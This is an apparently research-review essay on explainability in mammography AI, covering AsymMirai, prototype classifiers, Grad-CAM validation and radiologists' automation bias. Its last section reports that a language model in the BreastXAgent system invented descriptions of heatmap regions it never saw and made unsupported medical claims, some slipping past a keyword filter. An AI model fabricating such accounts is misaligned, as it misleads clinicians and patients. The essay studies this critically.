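Differences between the breasts may be the natural thing to inspect when predicting future cancer. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the risk model Mirai around this idea. It keeps Mirai's CNN but replaces the later stages with a module that measures local differences between the left and right breasts. Diagnostic Imaging reports that leaving out Mirai's transformer preserves the link between the features and their positions in the image.

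Grad-CAM's separate heatmaps can leave the breast with the lower value blank, which a difference map avoids. The chest CT classifier of Cîrlig and colleagues also has a built-in difference term, but it reduces each breast to a list of features before subtracting, which loses the location.

The study covered 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients, according to Health Tech World's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*. AsymMirai predicted cancer over one to five years almost as well as Mirai. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that local differences were important to Mirai's predictions.

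The result is good evidence that left-right differences predict cancer, but weaker evidence about how Mirai makes its predictions, because two models can perform similarly while using different information. A left-right difference would also miss much of the information in breast density, which Mirai seems to use when cancer is several years away. AsymMirai's map can show a radiologist where the breasts differ, but the features it compares are unnamed outputs of Mirai's CNN.

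### Annotation, accuracy and doubts about the examples

Built-in explanations can require more work from radiologists. Li and colleagues call pixel-level outlines very difficult to obtain in practice. The prototype classifier needed detailed marks on only 30 images (Moffett and colleagues report 15), but it also needed a margin label for every mass, which most public datasets lack. GMIC avoids this extra work, and outlines would have improved it little. When Shen and colleagues added heatmaps from a network trained on lesion outlines, the AUC of the combined models rose only from 0.930 to 0.931.

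The evidence on accuracy is mixed. GMIC outperformed the ordinary CNNs in its own study, so a built-in heatmap need not make a classifier less accurate. The prototype classifier is more restricted because it must judge cancer from the mass's margin alone, without its shape or density. Its AUC for cancer at Emory was 0.74, compared with 0.80 for VGG-16. With cut-offs chosen on the Duke data, both classifiers flagged 26 of the 27 malignant images there, but the prototype classifier also flagged 65 of the 76 benign ones, while VGG-16 flagged 43.

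A more basic doubt is whether the model matches two images for the reason a radiologist would infer. Barnett and colleagues state that their explanation is guaranteed to match the model's reasoning. This is true of the arithmetic, because the margin scores are calculated from the similarities. But the model measures similarity as the distance between two lists of 512 numbers, while a radiologist compares two pictures. Both pictures may show spicules while the numbers are close because of similar brightness or image grain. The radiologist would then accept a plausible but incorrect reason for the match.

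The location of a match is also less exact than it looks. In a standard VGG-16, a cell of the 14 × 14 grid can depend on an area 196 pixels wide, almost the whole of a 224-pixel input. The central pixels usually matter most, but a match inside the lesion can still contain information from outside it. Moffett and colleagues are therefore too confident when they rule out background tissue as a cause of the poor results at Emory. Researchers could test what a prototype responds to by removing the spicules from an image, or changing only its grain, and measuring the similarity again.

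Even a correct match may not mean much to the person reading it, because radiologists disagree about margins and one may see no resemblance where another finds it obvious. None of the studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed, whether of built-in or post-hoc explanations, tested those explanations on radiologists at work. The reviewers still see an advantage in built-in designs, which make clearer claims for researchers to test, such as "this margin resembles that one" rather than "this area was important".

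### What post-hoc heatmaps still offer

Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it works on an existing CNN. A hospital cannot add prototypes to a classifier it already uses without training a new one, which would have its own errors and need its own validation. It can apply Grad-CAM to the original if the developer gives access to the feature maps and gradients. If only the score is available, occlusion still works.

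The difference between some post-hoc heatmaps and built-in ones is also overstated in the debate. Before rescaling, a CAM heatmap is as exact for its one layer as the prototype classifier's arithmetic. But the feature maps it adds up aren't labelled, so the heatmap doesn't give a reason either.

Built-in designs leave parts of the calculation unexplained, which post-hoc methods can examine. For example, GMIC's patch weights show which of the six patches counted most, but not which features the second CNN detected in them. Covering part of a patch and recording the change in the score would help locate those features.

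## How heatmaps affect readers' decisions

A heatmap can change a radiologist's decision whether or not it accurately reflects how the classifier reached its score. It may help the radiologist notice a cancer or reject a wrong score, but it may also make a wrong score more convincing.

### What an experiment needs to compare

A study could test which of these happens by having the same radiologists read the same cases without AI, with a score, and with a score plus a heatmap. Comparing only the first and last conditions isn't enough, because the score alone could account for any improvement. The order of the conditions should vary between radiologists, with several weeks between readings, so that the effects of practice and memory aren't mistaken for an effect of the heatmap. A fourth condition with a random heatmap would show whether the heatmap's content matters or whether any coloured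 overlay makes radiologists look longer.

The cases must also include enough wrong scores, and the results for these need separate reporting. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A radiologist might make this many correct decisions:

| Condition | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Heatmap that makes every score more convincing | 76 | 4 | 80 |
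| Heatmap that exposes wrong scores | 72 | 14 | 86 |

In the second row, the radiologist now accepts more of the AI's mistakes, but overall accuracy is unchanged. The heatmap might also make the radiologist more confident without changing any decisions. Recording the radiologist's confidence in each decision would reveal this effect.

### Four tiers of validation

Pesapane and colleagues looked for evidence of this kind in their systematic review. They searched five databases for studies published between January 2015 and mid-January 2026 that used mammograms and included an explanation of the AI's output. Of 54 records, 14 studies qualified. Ten dealt with detecting or classifying lesions and four with predicting risk or outcomes. The reviewers placed each study in the highest tier it reached:

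| Tier | How the researchers checked the explanation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By judging whether it looked plausible | 5 |
| 2 | By measuring it on their own data | 7 |
| 3 | By testing it on data from elsewhere | 2 |
| 4 | By studying its effect on readers or their workflow | 0 |

Talaat and colleagues' study, which shows selected examples, is in tier 1, and Cerekci and colleagues' pointing game is in tier 2. The two studies in tier 3 are GMIC and the multi-site test of the prototype classifier. Camurdan and colleagues' study arguably belongs in tier 3 too, since they measured how much of each lesion their heatmaps covered at a second hospital, but the reviewers credit them only with testing the classifier's performance there.

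The tiers do not separate plausibility from faithfulness. A study could reach tier 3 by comparing heatmaps with lesion outlines at two hospitals, without testing whether the heatmaps show what the classifier used.

The review left out conference papers, studies of other modalities, and mixed studies without separate mammography results. It also left out preprints, but its table of criteria excludes all of them, while its text excludes only those with too little detail about their methods. The reviewers did not register their protocol in advance. They included 14 studies from 22 full-text reports and explained only seven of the eight exclusions.

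Although the fourth tier is empty, at least two mammography experiments from the search period involved both radiologists and explanations. In one, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists classified crops of 200 suspicious lesions. The title reports a benefit, but a crop already shows the radiologist where the lesion is, so the result may not apply to heatmaps on whole mammograms. The other experiment, with 92 radiologists, found little benefit from explanations.

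### Following wrong advice

AI advice can strongly influence radiologists even without a heatmap. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for this bias in 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with BI-RADS categories supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

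| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment used suggested BI-RADS categories, not heatmaps. The radiologists had AI suggestions for every reading, so the table does not show how they would have done on the same mammograms without AI. A wrong BI-RADS category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. Still, the differences are so large that wrong suggestions almost certainly influenced the radiologists, including the most experienced ones.

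*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2026 eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial system. The system drew polygons around suspicious regions and gave each a score. In the 14 cancer cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Remembering the first reading should have helped them in the second, so memory cannot easily explain the drop.

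With AI, the readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often on the missed cancer cases (0.44 times per second, down from 0.47). The article also reports shorter fixations in these cases (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56), but the researchers' conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), gives those figures for the AI's false alarms. Either way, the differences are much smaller than the fall in sensitivity.

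The AI's false marks did less harm, and specificity in cases with such marks rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. In one normal case, the AI made three marks, all scored 35% or lower, and the number of readers who wrongly marked an area for recall fell from six to two. A low score may have reassured them about an area they would have found suspicious without AI.

When a classifier misses a cancer, Grad-CAM could affect readers differently than the commercial system did. That system showed no mark on a missed cancer, whereas a rescaled Grad-CAM heatmap has a red area somewhere in almost every image. In Cerekci and colleagues' test, the heatmap's peak fell on missed cancers about as often as on detected ones, so it might direct a radiologist to a cancer the classifier missed. But normal mammograms would have red areas too, and radiologists who learned to ignore those could also ignore red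 areas over cancers.

### Adding explanations

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) tested whether explanations protect against wrong AI advice, using 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists on 15 mammography examinations. In the first of two studies, radiologists received no, partial or extensive information explaining the AI's suggestions. The second tried to influence their attitude to AI beforehand. Radiologists followed both correct and incorrect suggestions, and neither approach did much to prevent this. The abstract refers only to "informational inputs", so this is evidence about explanations in general, not heatmaps specifically.

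Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 28 American clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten images at each of five stages:

1. No AI.
2. The AI's classification.
3. The classification with a probability for each class.
4. The same information with the suspected tumour's location.
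5. The same information with areas of high and low confidence in the location.

No stage included a post-hoc heatmap. A U-Net located the tumour before a CNN classified the image, so the marked area showed where the U-Net found a suspected tumour, not which pixels influenced the CNN.

Clinicians reported 0.39 points more stress on a five-point scale when the location first appeared than when they had only the classification. Their reported mental effort did not change significantly. The stages always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could also have affected these results. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) conclude in a companion paper on the experiment, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

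The 2025 paper also reports that high AI confidence raised trust substantially and made clinicians over-reliant, but its results support this only weakly. The rise in trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.169). Compared with suggestions without a probability, clinicians' accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower when the AI's confidence was high (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower when it was low (p = 0.675). The smaller difference is significant and the much larger one is not, which is very odd, so two numbers in the table may have been swapped. The paper has better evidence that low AI confidence makes clinicians cautious. They trusted and agreed with low-confidence suggestions less, and took longer to decide.

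In another ultrasound experiment, reported in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists first assessed the images alone. They could then revise their answers after seeing the AI's estimated probability of cancer together with similar stored examples and each example's contribution. The experiment had no condition in which the radiologists saw the probability without the explanation, so any improvement could have come from the probability alone.

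### Grad-CAM next to wrong recommendations

Pesapane later led an experiment that compared AI advice with and without a heatmap. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations without AI, then with its recommendations, and finally with recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The readings were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one BI-RADS-like category, making them wrong but still plausible.

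Radiologists saw the AI's advice before making their own decision in half of the altered cases, and after an initial reading in the other half. The researchers counted how often radiologists who had made an initial reading switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

| When the wrong advice appeared | Followed without heatmap | Followed with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
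| After an initial reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

This is the most direct evidence that Grad-CAM can help radiologists reject wrong advice, and the effect is large. The least experienced radiologists benefited most. When the advice came first, they followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. But each experience group had only two radiologists.

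The fixed order is a serious weakness because the radiologists saw the heatmaps only on their third reading of the same examinations, after they had already used the AI's advice once. By then, they may have learned to distrust the advice or remembered some of the cases. Half of the radiologists should have seen the heatmaps in the second round and the recommendations alone in the third.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have made them easier to spot. They changed the recommendation, but if they left the heatmap unchanged, it still reflected the network's original prediction, and a radiologist might have noticed that the two did not match. When a network itself makes a mistake, its heatmap is computed from the mistaken prediction and may look consistent with it.

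A rescaled heatmap does not show how strong the evidence for cancer is, so it isn't obvious how Grad-CAM could expose an error of one category. Perhaps the coloured areas simply made the radiologists look again. A random heatmap might have had some of the same effect.

The statistics are also a little puzzling. When the advice came first, the raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.38 for following wrong advice with heatmaps versus without. The adjusted odds ratio is 0.56, a weaker effect, and its confidence interval (0.44 to 0.71) is much narrower than expected from 360 decisions.

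On the unaltered cases, radiologists' accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI recommendations and heatmaps. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the recommendations. The test also had far more cancers (50%) and AI errors than ordinary screening, so its results do not predict how often radiologists would follow wrong recommendations in practice.

Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap "indicates where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises radiologists to form their own opinion before they see the AI's output, and to treat a heatmap as a reason to look again, never as reassurance.

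### Evidence from chest X-rays

*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence from another organ. Three radiologists, two of them still in training, assessed 160 chest X-rays, 110 of which showed pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They first saw each X-ray with the AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well.

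The images came with 70 Grad-CAM heatmaps, 70 heatmaps based on a transformer's attention weights, and 20 controls. Ten controls were artificial heatmaps drawn from the true outline of the pneumothorax, and ten were random patterns.

Heatmaps made almost no difference to readers' accuracy. Sensitivity rose from 64% (211 of 330 readings) to 65% (216 of 330), and specificity stayed at 84%. Grad-CAM brought no improvement. Attention heatmaps accounted for three of the five additional detections, so at least two came with control heatmaps.

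In the 210 readings where the AI was wrong, the published counts show that the radiologists were right 119 times before seeing the heatmap and 121 times afterwards. Heatmaps therefore hardly helped them reject wrong predictions. This conflicts with the large effect in the mammography experiment, but the radiologists here had just given an answer and may have been reluctant to change it.

Radiologists nevertheless rated 39% of the Grad-CAM heatmaps and 47% of the attention heatmaps as useful. These ratings do not reliably show whether heatmaps improve decisions, just as the radiologists' comments on ultrasound heatmaps did not reliably show whether those heatmaps were faithful. The heatmaps' one clear use was to reveal a shortcut in the classifier, as some highlighted a chest tube instead of the collapsed lung.

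Jabbour and colleagues found a larger effect of wrong advice in a study also outside breast imaging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% with predictions from a deliberately biased AI and to 63.9% when explanations accompanied those predictions. The difference of 2.2 percentage points was not statistically significant.

### What marketed systems display

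Commercial mammography systems in recent reader studies mark separate regions rather than colouring the whole breast. The system in the eye-tracking experiment with ten readers drew polygons and showed only regions scoring at least 10 out of 100. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested a system approved in the United States and Europe that scores regions from 1 to 100. Readers' mean AUC on 150 examinations was higher with this system than without it. The system marks calcifications with diamonds and soft-tissue lesions with circles, according to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*.

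These marks look like the output of a detector, but software could also produce them by applying a cut-off to a heatmap and drawing a polygon around what remains. The reader studies describe the display, but a manufacturer's regulatory documents would be a better source for how the software computes the marks.

Region scores, like the heatmaps of the New York University ultrasound system, have a fixed scale, so readers can tell a weak mark from a strong one. However, the scores do not show what made a region suspicious.

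Marks also have risks. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested a commercial system that gave each examination a positive or negative result and marked the images. Half of the women had cancer. With AI, radiologists' specificity rose from 67% to 86%, but sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. The researchers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. This may partly explain why it made readers less likely to recall women.

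Older computer-aided detection systems also drew marks on mammograms. American hospitals adopted them widely, but Pesapane notes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit.

Regulation gives manufacturers little specific reason to add heatmaps. In the United States, software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device whether or not it explains its output, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. Few research systems become products anyway. Only 45 of the 371 cancer-imaging studies that Fotopoulos reviewed reported building their explanations into a decision support system, and few of those systems reached clinical use.

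### Text drafted from a heatmap

Some researchers now use language models, programs that generate text from a prompt, to turn a classifier's output into a written report. Turab, Vavekanand and Fatima (2026), in *BreastXAgent*, built such a system for breast density:

1. A CNN assigns the mammogram to one of the four density categories and gives a confidence score.
2. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for that category.
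3. A language model drafts a report from the category, the confidence score and the heatmap's file name.
4. Software searches the draft for forbidden claims, such as a diagnosis, and replaces the whole draft with a standard text if it finds one.

The language model never receives the heatmap itself, so it has no basis for describing which areas the heatmap highlights. Without strict instructions or the final check, it described them anyway. In one draft it wrote that Grad-CAM "clearly shows" fibroglandular tissue in the upper outer part of the breast and suggested that the changes were benign. Turab and colleagues found that 75% of drafts produced without these safeguards overstated what Grad-CAM could show and 62.5% made unsupported medical claims. Strict instructions reduced the first figure to 12.5%, and the complete system reduced both to zero.

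That zero offers limited reassurance, because the software looks for particular words and phrases. The paper's own example of a safe report says that the strongest activation was in the central to lower part of the breast and that internal tissue patterns had mainly influenced the result. The language model could not have learned either detail from a file name, but the statement passed because it avoided the forbidden wording.

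The percentages may be based on fewer cases than the 160 mammograms in the paper. Every rate in the main comparison is a multiple of 1/16, as it would be if the researchers had evaluated only 16 different cases.

A written report could lead radiologists to trust a heatmap more than they should. It tells them what a red area means, which the heatmap alone leaves open, and they may not realise that the program invented that meaning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. Turab and colleagues did not test their reports on readers. Showing radiologists the same heatmaps with accurate text, deliberately wrong text and no text would measure how much the wording alone changes their decisions.
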